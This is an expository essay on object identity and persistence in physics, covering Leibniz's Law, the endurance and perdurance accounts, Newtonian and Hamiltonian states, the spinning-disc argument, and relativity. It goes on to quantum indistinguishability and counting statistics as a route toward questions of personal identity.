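# Object identity and persistence in physics, and what indistinguishable particles imply for personal identity

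## Identity, persistence and the three claims

Object identity concerns what makes a thing found at one time the same thing as one found at another, and whether the physical world contains any such sameness. For example, suppose a helium ion with one electron captures a second and later releases one. According to Goyal (2026), in *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts*, there is no fact of the matter about whether the electron that leaves is the one that came in.

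The answer might bear on people because people consist of electrons, protons and neutrons. Someone asked to explain why the woman who wakes on Tuesday is the one who fell asleep on Monday will probably say that she has the same body, made of mostly the same matter. If there is no fact about which electron is which, that explanation may fail. Some writers go much further. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, takes the physics to show that a person and an exact copy would both be originals. Whether any such conclusion follows depends on the meaning of a few terms that everyday speech uses loosely.

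### Kinds of sameness

"The same" has two meanings. Things are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, and numerically identical if they are one and the same thing. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference with billiard balls, in a passage quoted in *Timeless Identity* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Two white balls may be exactly alike and still be two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball. When physicists call particles of one kind "identical particles", they mean that the particles have the same mass, charge and spin, so calling two electrons identical does not imply that they are one electron.

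Numerical identity can hold at a single time (the table in the next room is my favorite table) or across times (it is the table you bought last year). Either way, it obeys Leibniz's Law: if x is y, then whatever is true of x is true of y. Swartz (2001) shows in *Beyond Experience* that the law allows change, even though a banana that is unripe on Monday and overripe on Friday seems to differ from itself. If Monday's banana is Friday's banana, then Friday's banana was also unripe on Monday, and Monday's banana is also overripe on Friday. The law doesn't require the banana to have the same properties on both days.

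Leibniz's Law also makes identity transitive. Suppose a is b and b is c, but a is not c. Then b has a property that a lacks, being identical with c, so a is not b, which contradicts the assumption. Transitivity makes it awkward to claim that one person has turned into two.

Saying that there is "no fact of the matter" about identity raises a less obvious problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) sets out an argument by Gareth Evans and Nathan Salmon that identity is never indeterminate. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a is b. It is determinate that a is a, so a has a property that b lacks, that of being determinately identical with a. By Leibniz's Law, a is therefore not b, and the question has an answer after all. Defenders of indeterminate identity reply that "not identical" falls short of "determinately distinct". Another reply is that the indeterminacy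 lies in language. If a club changes its rules, members and premises, the question whether it is still the old club may lack an answer only because "the old club" never picked out exactly one thing. This reply is harder to apply to the electron, because it is alone both before its capture and after its release, and a name seems to fit it well enough at those times.

The converse of Leibniz's Law, the identity of indiscernibles, is much more contentious. It is the principle that no two things share all their properties. If every property counts, this is trivially true, because being identical with a particular sphere is a property only that sphere can have. To make the principle substantive, philosophers restrict which properties count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* distinguishes a version that admits only "pure" properties, those that involve no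 particular object (being next to a tower, but not being next to the Eiffel Tower), from a stronger one that admits only pure properties a thing has independently of its surroundings. Max Black's 1952 thought experiment challenges both versions. It describes a universe containing only two iron spheres, alike in size, color, temperature and every other quality. Each is the same distance from a sphere just like itself, so even their relations match. If such a universe is possible, two distinct things can be exactly alike.

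On one view, the spheres are two because each has a haecceity (from the Latin *haec*, "this"), a bare "thisness" that makes it that very thing, whatever it is like. The idea goes back to John Duns Scotus (d. 1308). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) describes a history of the world that matches the actual one in every quality, except that you never exist and a distinct individual, Double, lives your life with your looks and memories. Haecceitism is the view that a possible world could differ from the actual one solely in which individuals fill which roles. Someone who denies it holds that the story of Double describes the actual world again, with a different name for you. The same choice arises for two electrons that trade places.

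### Three accounts of lasting

To persist is to exist at more than one time as the same thing. In David Lewis's definition, quoted in *Persistence and Change*, a thing persists if, "somehow or other, it exists at various times", which leaves open how it does so. There are three main accounts of how things persist, and the banana example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* (2004) can illustrate all of them.

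On the endurance view, the same whole banana is in the bowl on Monday and on Friday. It has spatial parts, such as a stalk and a skin, but no parts spread out in time. Endurantists must then explain how one whole thing can be both unripe and overripe. Many make ripeness a relation to times, so that the banana is unripe-on Monday and overripe-on Friday, which is no odder than being bigger than one thing and smaller than another. Lewis objected that ripeness, or shape, would then no longer be something the banana has in itself. Endurantists can reply that unripeness is an ordinary property, and that only the banana's having it is relative to Monday. A more drastic reply is presentism, the doctrine that only the present exists, so that on Friday there is no unripe Monday banana to conflict with the overripe one.

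Perdurance treats time more like space. The banana is a four-dimensional object that extends from its growth to its decay, and only one temporal part of it lies in the bowl on Monday. An unripe part and an overripe part can belong to one banana, just as a warm head and cold feet can belong to one person. Sider defends temporal parts in a chapter of that name, starting from the familiar timeline, which lays out a life like a distance. Critics object that nothing changes on this view, because each part has its ripeness permanently and the four-dimensional whole is neither ripe nor unripe. Perdurantists answer that "the banana is unripe on Monday" is true because its Monday part is unripe, and that change is just a difference between temporal parts.

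On the stage view, which Hawley defends in *How Things Persist*, the word "banana" refers to the momentary thing in the bowl now. That stage is overripe without qualification. It was unripe on Monday only in the sense that it stands in close causal relations to an earlier stage that was unripe. *Lawful Persistence* (Builes and Teitel 2022) points out that perdurantists and stage theorists agree about what fundamentally exists and disagree about what ordinary words pick out. On the stage view, no banana stage on Friday is numerically identical with a stage on Monday, but the ordinary claim "it's the same banana" is still true.

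Looking harder at the bowl will not decide between these accounts. Swartz describes someone who watches a painting for five minutes and sees no change. Some medieval philosophers held that even then the watcher sees an endless succession of momentary paintings, each of which God creates to replace the last. Observation alone does not refute this theory of successive creation, though nobody takes it seriously today. Goyal therefore distinguishes persistence, which concerns what exists, from reidentification, the procedure for establishing that a thing found now is the thing found earlier. A thing might persist even if nobody could reidentify it. Whether we should still believe that it persists then is a further question, which is pressing for electrons.

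### States, dynamics and amplitudes

A physical theory typically describes states and dynamics. A state is a full specification of a system at one time, in the theory's terms, and the dynamics are the laws that determine how the state changes. For a ball thrown straight up, the state is its height and velocity. If we ignore the air, the only rule in the dynamics is that gravity reduces the upward velocity by 9.8 meters per second every second. A ball that leaves the ground at 20 meters per second is 15.1 meters up after one second and still rising at 10.2 meters per second. Applying the same rule to this new state gives the next one, and so on until the ball lands.

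Quantum theory keeps this scheme, but its states generally fix only the probabilities of measurement results, which are calculated from amplitudes. An amplitude is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. The probability is the square of the length, so an arrow of length 0.3 gives a probability of 0.09.

The peculiar part comes when an outcome can arise in two ways. If something records which way it happened, the probabilities add as they would for dice: 0.09 and 0.09 make 0.18. If nothing anywhere records it, one adds the arrows first and squares afterwards. For amplitudes a and b at an angle θ to each other, the result is

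|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2|a||b| cos θ.

Two arrows of length 0.3 that point in the same direction add up to one of length 0.6, which gives a probability of 0.36. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel and the outcome never happens, even though either route alone would have allowed it. The last term in the formula, called interference, has no counterpart in the physics of balls.

Suppose two particles of the same kind start in two places and arrive at two others. They may go straight across or swap, and each possibility has an amplitude. Goyal derives the rule for combining the two amplitudes from more basic assumptions: they are added for particles called bosons, and one is subtracted from the other for fermions, which include electrons. If both amplitudes are 0.3 and point the same way, the probability is 0.36 for bosons and zero for fermions. For two particles of different kinds,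 which an experimenter could tell apart on arrival, it is 0.18. Laboratories can measure such differences, so the indistinguishability of particles, the fact that exchanging them makes no observable difference, matters much more in arguments about identity than the likeness of two billiard balls.

### The three claims

People who think that physics has overturned the ordinary idea of a lasting thing usually assert some mixture of the following.

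- (a) The laws of physics relate states of the world to one another, and contain no lasting objects.
- (b) The indistinguishability of particles shows that matter has no identity, so persons cannot owe their identity to matter.
- (c) Identity over time is a heuristic that evolution has built into minds, and not a feature of the world.

Yudkowsky holds versions of all three claims, and in his essays they support one another so closely that they read like a single thesis. But they are logically independent, so a reader can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

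A modern believer in successive creation could adopt the idea that identity is an evolved heuristic without any quantum theory. The world would contain only momentary objects, each with its own haecceity, and brains would link them into lasting things because animals that did so caught more prey. Matter would have identity at each moment, regardless of how electrons behave in experiments. The believer could even grant that the laws, as physicists write them, are about lasting particles, but would then have to stop reading those laws literally, arguing that physicists' brains evolved to use the same heuristic.

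One can also accept the claim about matter alone. Someone who thinks that electrons lack identity may still believe in other lasting things, such as a field or a whole system, and in laws about them. Goyal gives up the unconditional persistence of electrons but notes that physicists need lasting rods and clocks to say where and when a detector fired. Persons might last as orchestras do. Swartz mentions the Philadelphia Orchestra, which is arguably the same orchestra after sixty years and a complete change of players. The conclusion about persons does not need the premise about particles either, since Yudkowsky argues in *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* (2008) that it would also hold in a classical world.

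Builes and Teitel describe a Newtonian universe in which, at midnight next Tuesday, every particle ceases to exist and a numerically distinct one takes over its position and motion. Newton's laws hold throughout, because they constrain only how things are, not which things are that way. One can accept this and still believe that no such replacement ever happens, that each particle lasts, and that a person consists of particular particles, because there can be facts that the laws leave open. Merricks makes a related point in *There are no Criteria of Identity Over Time*, arguing that one can deny that identity over time has criteria without denying that things last. Builes and Teitel argue, however, that if the laws did not fix which objects come next, the world could be far more irregular than anyone supposes. They take this as a reason to think that the laws of our universe govern the individuals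 too.

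## Whether the laws of physics refer to things that last

The claim that the laws of physics contain no lasting objects rests on a short argument.

1. The dynamics takes the state at one time to the state at a later time.
2. A state lists the values of physical quantities at a single time.
3. No such list contains the information that something in it is the same thing as something in the list for another time.
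4. So the laws never mention a thing that lasts.

The rule that gives a thrown ball's next height and velocity doesn't mention whether it is still the same ball, which seems to support the view that the laws of physics don't refer to things that last. But with two balls in the air, calculating a velocity for each requires matching each current height to a height a moment earlier, and that looks very much like knowing which ball is which. Whether physicists can avoid this depends on what a theory includes in its states, so the argument has to be tested one theory at a time.

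### Newton's labelled particles

Newtonian mechanics describes N particles with N functions of time, x₁(t) to x_N(t), each of which gives the path of a single particle. The law of motion for particle i is

mᵢ d²xᵢ/dt² = Fᵢ(x₁, …, x_N).

In Newton's second law, the mass of particle i times its acceleration equals the force on it, which depends on the positions of all the particles at time t. The label i stays the same as t changes, so it links each position of the particle to its later ones. As textbooks write them, the laws therefore refer to things that last, and the third premise is false.

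Velocity relies on the label too. It is the limit of a ratio,

vᵢ(t) = lim (h → 0) [xᵢ(t + h) − xᵢ(t)] / h,

in which the numerator is the distance that one particle covers in the time h. The philosopher of physics Butterfield (2004), in *On the Persistence of Homogeneous Matter*, points out what would happen without that restriction. He could divide his distance from the Sun by any time shorter than eight minutes and credit himself with a speed greater than that of light.

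Perhaps the labels are only a convenience, since one could list the places that contain a particle at each time without saying which particle each one is. If the particles move in empty space, one can then recover their paths by following the continuous lines of occupied places. Butterfield's *On the Persistence of Particles* (2004) makes this idea precise. It also shows that endurantists and perdurantists can describe classical motion equally well. An endurantist uses one function that gives a particle's location throughout its life. A perdurantist uses many functions for shorter stretches, which agree wherever they overlap, and each description can be converted into the other. The equations of motion favor neither view, though Butterfield allows that philosophical considerations might.

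A collision is harder for the unlabelled description. Suppose two exactly similar point particles approach each other along a line, each at one meter per second, and afterwards one moves left and the other right at the same speed. They may have bounced or passed through each other. If contact lasts only an instant, the occupied places and the speeds are the same either way, and only the labels differ. Believers in lasting particles will say that these are two possible histories, while believers in claim (a) will say that they are two descriptions of one history. Newtonian mechanics is little help in deciding between these views, because it has trouble with such collisions anyway. Butterfield notes that under Newton's law of gravity, two colliding point particles would both have infinite kinetic energy when they met.

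### Velocity at an instant

A state that fixes what happens next must include something about motion as well as positions, which makes the labels harder to drop. The ball from the earlier example is 15.1 meters up twice, one second after launch and again at about 3.1 seconds, on the way down. Its height, its mass and the pull of gravity are the same both times, but it keeps rising the first time and keeps falling the second. *Instants and Instantaneous Velocity* (2011) gives a similar example, in which two baseballs pass each other in flight. A snapshot of that instant would not show which ball is going which way.

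Bertrand Russell's account of motion creates a dilemma for claim (a). In a passage that the same paper quotes, he wrote, "Motion consists merely in the occupation of different places at different times". On this view, now called the at-at theory, an arrow moves by being at one place at one time and at another place at another time. This answers Zeno, who had argued that an arrow never moves because at each instant it is in just one place. It also makes the arrow's velocity at noon a summary of its positions around noon. So if states include velocity, they contain information about other times, contrary to the second premise. If they leave velocity out, they do not determine later states, contrary to the first.

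Arntzenius (2000), in *Are There Really Instantaneous Velocities?*, compares the at-at theory with two rivals. The impetus theory, which has medieval ancestors, treats velocity as a further property that an object has at an instant and that causes its later positions. An object's state at an instant then includes the velocity needed to determine its future. But if velocity only causes motion, it is logically possible for an object to travel to the right while its velocity points to the left. The other rival denies that there are instants and holds that time is made up of intervals, each with some duration. *Instants and Instantaneous Velocity* objects that this does not rescue determinism, because a system would then have no instantaneous state that could determine its future.

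Arntzenius and David Albert require that the state at one instant not restrict the states at other instants by logic and definition alone. Velocity fails this test, since a particle that has a velocity at an instant must move smoothly for at least a moment before and after it. *Against Pointillisme about Mechanics* reports Sheldon Smith's reply that physicists have never chosen to obey such a requirement. They often break it. Butterfield finds that position, mass and charge are the only familiar classical quantities that are good candidates for belonging to a single instant. Even temperature and electrical conductivity depend on processes that take time.

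Butterfield also argues that velocity involves other times only slightly. An object with a velocity at noon could be anywhere at any other particular time. The only unconditional fact its velocity implies about other times is that the object exists throughout some interval around noon, which may be arbitrarily short. This is still a commitment to persistence, which a defender of claim (a) wanted to avoid, though it is negligible for most purposes.

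Another puzzle is which positions make up a velocity. In *A Puzzle About Rates of Change*, Builes and Teitel (2019) imagine throwing a frisbee to a friend and, years later, into New York's East River. The textbook definition of velocity quantifies over all times, and they show that, on standard assumptions about what grounds what, the frisbee's resting place in the river would then partly ground its speed on the earlier throw. That seems absurd. But if we count only positions within a short interval, the choice of interval is arbitrary, because a shorter one would do just as well. They leave the puzzle open, though they have some sympathy for the idea that spacetime isn't continuous. The same puzzle arises for every rate of change in physics, so replacing particles with something else won't remove it.

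### Momentum in the state

In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton reformulated mechanics in a way that suits claim (a) much better. A particle's state is now its position x and its momentum p, and the dynamics comes from a single function H, the energy written in terms of x and p. For a ball of mass m in gravity g, H = p²/2m + mgx, and Hamilton's equations are

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −mg.

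Suppose the ball weighs half a kilogram. One second after launch, its state is a height of 15.1 meters and a momentum of 5.1 kilogram-meters per second. The first equation shows that it is rising at 10.2 meters per second, and the second that it is losing 4.9 units of momentum per second. When the ball is at the same height on the way down, its momentum is −5.1, so the two states now differ.

This helps only if momentum is not defined as mass times velocity, as it is in school physics. Butterfield notes that physicists can instead take momentum as primitive and define velocity as momentum divided by mass. They can even characterize momentum without mentioning time, through its mathematical role in shifting a system from one place to another. The first two premises of the argument can then both be true. This does make momentum resemble impetus, because it is now a law rather than a definition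 that things move in the direction of their momentum, but I think a defender of claim (a) can accept that.

Each particle still has a label i, attached to its position xᵢ and momentum pᵢ. If the particles are all of one kind, we can drop the labels and lose little. The state is then an unlabelled list of positions and momenta, with one pair for each particle, and Hamilton's equations determine how this list changes over time. As long as the forces vary smoothly, two particles never come to share both position and momentum, so we can restore the labels by following each pair along its path. Hamiltonian mechanics is therefore compatible with particles that last, but it doesn't require them.

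### The spinning disc

Following a path lets us identify a particle over time in empty space, where there is always one nearest candidate for being the same particle, but this method fails for matter without gaps. Imagine two identical, perfectly circular discs made of continuous, completely uniform matter, with no atoms, grain or scratches. One is still, and the other is spinning about its center. If we list only how much matter of what kind there is at each place in a disc, the lists for the two discs match at every instant.

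Butterfield traces the argument to C. D. Broad in 1925 and, more recently, to Saul Kripke and David Armstrong, and notes that Leibniz used essentially the same one against Descartes in 1698. The argument is usually aimed at perdurance. A perdurantist needs to explain which momentary stages belong to one lasting object. The obvious answer, to follow the stages that most resemble one another, fails for the disc because a wedge at noon resembles every wedge of that size at 12:01 equally well. An endurantist can say that in the spinning disc the same wedge is somewhere else a minute later. For claim (a), the lesson would be that the state omits a physical fact about which matter is which.

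A real spinning disc can be told apart from a still one because it bulges at the rim, somebody set it going, and a finger on its edge would feel friction. Philosophers usually remove the bulge by stipulating that the disc is perfectly rigid. Butterfield shows that this isn't enough, because a rigid spinning disc still contains internal forces that hold it together. It also has more energy than a still one and therefore, by relativity, more mass. A better version, which he credits to Paul Mainwood and David Wallace, has two discs side by side that spin in the same direction in one possible world and in opposite directions in another. The bulges, forces and energies are the same in both worlds, so they can't be used to tell the worlds apart. Even this version fails in general relativity, where a spinning body drags the surrounding spacetime around with it and so deflects falling particles in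 a direction that depends on its spin.

In a universe without such effects, someone who accepts claim (a) may deny that there is a difference to explain. Craig Callender argues that worlds in which rotation has no effects are too unlike ours to matter. Butterfield expects that Theodore Sider, a leading defender of temporal parts, would say of the two-disc case that there need not be a fact about whether the directions match. This reply is consistent, but it means giving up what looks like a plain physical fact to save a philosophical account of it.

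Other perdurantists add something to the state. Adding velocity itself seems circular, because velocity presupposes the persistence that the perdurantist is trying to define. Armstrong proposed a special causal relation between successive stages, and David Lewis and Denis Robinson proposed properties that have the same size and direction as the velocities but are not velocities. Butterfield instead rejects instantaneous stages. Any stage with some duration, however short, has motion within it, and the perdurantist can explain persistence over longer periods in terms of persistence over shorter ones without ever reaching an instant. He admits that this defines persistence only in a weaker sense. It would also require a defender of claim (a) to give up strictly instantaneous states.

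In quantum theory, a still system and a spinning one differ at a single instant, even when their matter is distributed in the same way, so nobody has to track any part of them to tell them apart. Consider a single particle on a ring, equally likely to be found anywhere on it. An arrow at each point represents the particle's amplitude there. In one possible state, all the arrows point the same way, and the particle has no angular momentum. In another, the arrow makes one full turn as we go once around the ring, and the particle has one unit of angular momentum. The arrows have the same length in both states, so a measurement of position gives the same probabilities. If the arrow turns the other way around the ring, the rotation is reversed.

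More generally, Butterfield explains that a quantum state includes both position and momentum, and its description in terms of either determines the other, whereas Hamilton's mechanics specifies the two separately. He still does not dismiss the spinning disc on these grounds, because continuous classical matter could have existed and an account of persistence should cover it. That is a fair demand on a general theory of persistence, but claim (a) is about the laws of physics, and the quantum answer seems to me to be enough for the laws we actually have.

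### Fields and conserved quantities

A field assigns a value to every point of space at every time. The temperature in a room is an everyday example, and the electric and magnetic fields are the basic ones in classical physics. If u is the height of a stretched string at each point, it obeys the wave equation,

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x².

A bump travels along the string at speed c, but the string itself only moves up and down. Light is a wave of this kind without a string. The state consists of the field's value and its rate of change at each point, and the equation contains no label for any bump. When two similar bumps meet and separate, the string has the same shape at every moment whether we say they bounced or passed through each other. Few people feel that this description leaves out a fact, though they do feel that way about particles.

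Something does still need to stay the same. The rate of change of a field at a place compares its value there now with its value at the same place a moment later. Butterfield remarks that philosophers who discuss the spinning disc almost never ask what entitles them to talk of the same place at two times. People on a train and people on the platform will disagree about which places those are. Relativistic field theory removes the problem by assigning values to points of spacetime, each of which has its own date, so that no place has to last. A believer in lasting things can reply that the field as a whole lasts, and nothing in the equations rules that out. (In quantum field theory particles are themselves excitations of fields, and their number can vary.)

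The point particle is the best candidate for a lasting thing in classical physics, but it is hard to combine with classical fields. An accelerating charge radiates energy, so it should slow down. If it is alone in the universe, only its own field can slow it, but that field is infinite at the charge's position. Hendrik Lorentz and Paul Dirac tried to find a consistent way for a charge to act on itself, while John Wheeler and Richard Feynman tried to avoid self-interaction.

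Energy and electric charge last in another way. If ρ is the density of charge and j is its flow, conservation of charge is the equation

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·j = 0,

which means that the charge in a region changes only by the amount that crosses the boundary. The equation is about amounts. If five joules of energy enter a box from the left, five enter from the right, and five later leave, no one can say which five they were. This isn't ignorance, since the theory contains nothing that the answer could be about, any more than a bank records which of your dollars paid the rent. Conservation therefore provides permanence without permanent objects, and may explain some of the appeal of the idea that an unchanging stuff underlies all change.

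If the disc in the spinning disc example has a uniform electric charge, the charge density at each place stays constant whether or not the disc spins, and the conservation equation holds in both cases. But a spinning charged disc carries a current around its center, which produces a magnetic field, so its electromagnetic state differs from that of a stationary disc at every instant. A physicist can calculate what happens next from the charge density, the current and the fields, without identifying any bit of charge at one time with a bit at another.

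### Strings of events

In *The Ultimate Constituents of Matter* (1915), Russell concluded from the physics of his day that a lasting thing is a series of momentary things. The man who appears to roll down a hill in a film is really a succession of pictures, each of a different momentary man, and Russell thought that a man in the street is also a succession of momentary men. Continuity and causal laws link these men, but they are not numerically identical. Russell compared a lasting thing to the trombone part in a symphony. The symphony consists of notes, and the part is only a useful way of grouping the ones the trombone plays.

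In the 1920s Russell developed this view for relativity and the new atomic physics. He treated events as basic and an electron as a string of events, each of which lets us infer the next by a law. There might be a permanent electron underneath the events, but we could never have evidence of it, because the events alone would account for everything we observe. Like most arguments from economy, this gives us a reason not to assert that a permanent electron exists, but not a reason to deny it.

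Buddhist philosophers had reached a position similar to Russell's many centuries earlier. According to their doctrine of momentariness, everything perishes as soon as it arises, and what we call a lasting thing is a series of momentary things, each causing the next, like a flame that burns through the night. Vasubandhu and Dharmakirti defended this doctrine with arguments that don't depend on physics. Vasubandhu argued that things need no outside cause to perish, so nothing delays their perishing. Dharmakirti argued that to exist is to have effects, and that an unchanging thing would have to produce all its effects at once or none at all.

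If things are strings of events, some relation must join the events into one string. The psychologist Kurt Lewin named this relation "genidentity" in 1922, and philosophers of science such as Hans Reichenbach and Rudolf Carnap adopted the concept. Genidentity holds between different stages, so it is not identity and need not behave like it. Perry (2017), in *Identity and Self-Knowledge*, illustrates this with two California highways that merge to cross the Golden Gate Bridge. If two stretches of road belong to one highway whenever a path joins them, then Highway 1 and Highway 101 are a single highway. One can repair the rule, perhaps by excluding U-turns, but identity needs no such repair because it is transitive by logic alone.

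Some philosophers wanted to replace identity with genidentity in science. Perry thinks this is unnecessary, and I find his reason convincing. The four legs and the top of a kitchen table are five different things, but they all belong to one table because they stand in certain relations. In the same way, Monday's and Tuesday's stages may be different events and yet belong to one lasting table. Russell's events would then explain what a table's persistence consists in, and the table would still persist. Perry adds that the stages themselves have identity over time if they last at all. Russell's do, since he gave each a very brief duration, which he thought was probably longer than a mathematical instant.

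The spinning disc is a problem for Russell as well. In uniform matter, an event at one place is followed by similar events on every side, and continuity doesn't determine which of them is next in the string. He would have to rely on the causal laws, and hence on momentum or something like it, to decide which events belong to the same string.

### Relativity and the division into instants

The phrase "the state at a time" is ambiguous in special relativity, because there is no unique way to divide the world into instants. Suppose two lamps are one light-second apart, about 300,000 kilometers, and flash together according to clocks at rest beside them. For a traveler moving from one lamp toward the other at 60 percent of the speed of light, the lamp ahead flashes 0.75 seconds before the lamp behind. Both descriptions are equally good, and each gives a different succession of states.

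The scheme of states and dynamics still works despite this. We can choose any suitable way of slicing spacetime, list the fields on one slice and calculate them on the next, and the results will agree with those from any other suitable slicing. In general relativity, this works for many spacetimes but not all. In 1949 Kurt Gödel found a solution of Einstein's equations in which spacetime cannot be divided into successive instants. The argument for claim (a) could not be made in Gödel's universe, because there would be no state of the world at a time.

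Relativity also gives world lines, the paths of objects through spacetime, a more natural role than slices. If you fly to a star and back at 60 percent of the speed of light while ten years pass on Earth, your clock will show eight years. Every observer will agree on both figures. Each figure belongs to a particular world line and doesn't depend on any slicing. This seems to count against claim (a), since a world line is the whole history of something. But Russell could answer that a particle is its world line, a string of events like any other, rather than something that travels along it.

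Some philosophers think relativity establishes that objects have temporal parts. Relativity has no unique present, which makes presentism hard to defend, and presentism was one way for endurantists to explain change. Yuri Balashov bases his argument for temporal parts on length contraction. A rod that is one meter long at rest is only 0.8 meters long for an observer who passes it at 60 percent of the speed of light. If the rod is a four-dimensional object, its different lengths are like the different shapes of slices cut from a sausage at different angles. A perdurantist can therefore explain how the rod's lengths are related, and Balashov doubts that an endurantist can.

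Endurantists can explain the rod's various lengths equally well. On either view, the rod occupies a four-dimensional region of spacetime, and the shape of this region explains the lengths, whether the rod is spread out over the region or wholly present on every slice of it. Butterfield's translation between the two descriptions of motion also carries over to relativistic spacetimes. He does not think physics favors perdurance overall, and the argument from lengths gives little reason to disagree.

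### Physics without time

The British physicist Julian Barbour goes further and removes time itself. When physicists apply the standard methods of quantum theory to general relativity, they get the Wheeler-DeWitt equation, which can be written HΨ = 0. Ψ assigns an amplitude to every possible configuration of the universe, meaning an arrangement of all matter together with the geometry of space. Time doesn't appear in this equation, so Ψ doesn't change with time as it does in an ordinary quantum equation.

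Barbour takes the equation literally. All the configurations exist, and none of them turns into another, so nothing happens and therefore nothing lasts. Some configurations, including the one you are in, contain what look like records of a past, such as fossils and memories. Barbour calls these configurations time capsules and conjectures that Ψ gives them especially large amplitudes, which would explain why we seem to live in a world with a history.

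Yudkowsky uses Barbour's picture to support his view of identity. He argues that because the universe is expanding, it never returns to an earlier configuration, so we can do without the idea that amplitudes change. On this view, there is only a fixed pattern of amplitudes, in which some configurations are causally related to others. He compares it to a river that never flows but still has a direction. You now and you a second from now would share no basic constituents, but cause and effect would connect them.

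All this is speculative, as Yudkowsky says of timeless physics. There is no complete and tested quantum theory of gravity. No experiment has confirmed the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, which lacks a rigorous mathematical definition in the general case. Physicists also disagree about how to interpret the equation, and many try to recover time by treating one part of the universe as a clock for the rest. Barbour's conjecture about time capsules is also unproven.

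Yudkowsky's inference is also open to doubt on its own terms. The universe never repeats a configuration, so it is always changing, but a thing can change without being replaced. The ball's states at one second and at two seconds are different points in Hamilton's mechanics too, with nothing in common, but nobody concludes that there were two balls. A thing's states are not parts of it. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the further assumption that configurations are the basic constituents of reality, which is a philosophical reading of the physics.

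If Barbour is right, the conclusion of claim (a) is true, since there are no lasting objects, but its account of the laws is false, because no dynamics takes one state to a later one.

### A verdict for each theory

| Theory | What its states contain | Do its laws refer to lasting things? |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian particles | Positions and velocities of labelled particles | Yes, through the labels and the definition of velocity |
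| Hamiltonian particles | Positions and momenta | Only through labels, which are optional for particles of one kind |
| Classical fields | Values and rates of change at each point | Not to objects within the field; the field itself may count as lasting |
| Quantum mechanics | Amplitudes, which fix both position and momentum probabilities | To a system that has the state; its particles are a separate question |
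| Relativity | Values on a chosen slice of spacetime | It describes world lines, which may be lasting things or strings of events |
| Barbour's timeless physics | Amplitudes for whole configurations, with no time | No, but it has no dynamics either |

Claim (a) is therefore false of Newton's mechanics as he and most textbooks present it, but defensible for most later physics. The defensible version is weaker than the original, because although physicists can usually write the laws without identifying any object at two times, they can usually also write them with lasting objects and get the same predictions. Physicists then have to choose between the two formulations on other grounds, such as simplicity. Quantum particles of the same kind might be an exception, because how physicists treat their labels affects the probabilities that experiments measure.

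## What it means for particles to be indistinguishable

Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that particles of the same kind are "absolutely indistinguishable". Physicists and philosophers have repeated this ever since, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Goyal lists six meanings, four of which matter for questions of identity. Depending on the writer, two particles are indistinguishable if

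- they have the same fixed properties, such as mass, charge and spin;
- exchanging their labels makes no difference to anything observable;
- no observer could keep track of which is which; or
- their joint state is symmetric or antisymmetric, meaning that an exchange of labels leaves it unchanged or only reverses its sign.

A pair of particles can meet some of these conditions and not others. Two electrons in traps in different laboratories have the same fixed properties, but a physicist can keep track of them by their locations. Physicists usually do not use an antisymmetric state for such a pair, because what Goyal calls the no-overlap rule lets them treat particles whose states do not overlap as separate systems. The states of the two electrons in a helium atom do overlap, so physicists have to use an antisymmetric state, and nobody can say which electron is which.

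Goyal reads Dirac as believing that electrons are lasting individuals that even an ideal observer could never identify again later. Goyal also shows that the whole procedure for modelling atoms and materials can be stated without the word "indistinguishable". So the success of those models supports the mathematics, but not any particular account of what the word means.

### Two particles in two boxes

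The best-known argument that quantum particles lack identity starts with counting possible arrangements, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000). Suppose two particles of the same kind can each be in a left box or a right box, and each box has only one state. Classical particles have four possible arrangements: both left, both right, particle 1 left and particle 2 right, or the reverse. If these are equally probable, the chance of finding one particle in each box is 1/2. Bosons have only three arrangements, because having one particle in each box counts as a single arrangement. Fermions cannot share a state, so their only arrangement is one particle in each box.

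| Arrangement | Classical particles | Bosons | Fermions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Both right | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| One in each | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

In 1931 the mathematician Hermann Weyl compared the particles to identical twins called Mike and Ike. If Mike and Ike were people, it would make a difference which of them was in which box. In quantum theory it makes no difference, and Weyl concluded that "one cannot demand an alibi of an electron". According to the more general argument from counting, classical particles must have some identity over and above their properties, because exchanging two of them produces a new arrangement, while quantum particles have no such identity, because exchanging them does not.

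The count for bosons is older than quantum mechanics. Imagine N particles as crosses in a row, with C − 1 strokes dividing the row into C boxes. The number of different rows is

(N + C − 1)! / [N! (C − 1)!],

where N! means 1 × 2 × … × N. Max Planck used this formula in 1900 to distribute units of energy over oscillators. As Saunders (2005) remarks in *On the Explanation for Quantum Statistics*, it seemed natural to Planck not to ask which unit went to which oscillator, since a unit was only an amount of energy. The formula became puzzling when physicists applied it to things they thought of as particles.

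The differences between the three counts shrink as the number of boxes grows. With 100 boxes, two classical particles have 10,000 arrangements and share a box in 100 of them, or 1 percent. Two bosons have 5,050 arrangements and share a box in 100, or nearly 2 percent. Two fermions have 4,950 arrangements and never share a box. Helium gas at room temperature and ordinary pressure has roughly 300,000 available states for every atom, so two atoms are rarely in the same state, and all three counts give almost the same predictions. The choice of count matters when particles are crowded, like the electrons in a metal.

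### Symmetric and antisymmetric states

Quantum theory arrives at these counts by restricting the joint states that particles can have. Let L(1)R(2) be the state in which particle 1 is in the left box and particle 2 in the right. To describe two bosons or two fermions with one in each box, physicists use neither this state nor its reverse, but a combination of both:

Ψ± = [L(1)R(2) ± R(1)L(2)] / √2.

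The plus sign is for bosons and the minus sign for fermions. Dividing by √2 makes the probabilities add up to 1. Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 turns each term into the other, which leaves the plus state unchanged and reverses the sign of the minus state. The change of sign has no observable effect, because it disappears when the amplitudes are squared.

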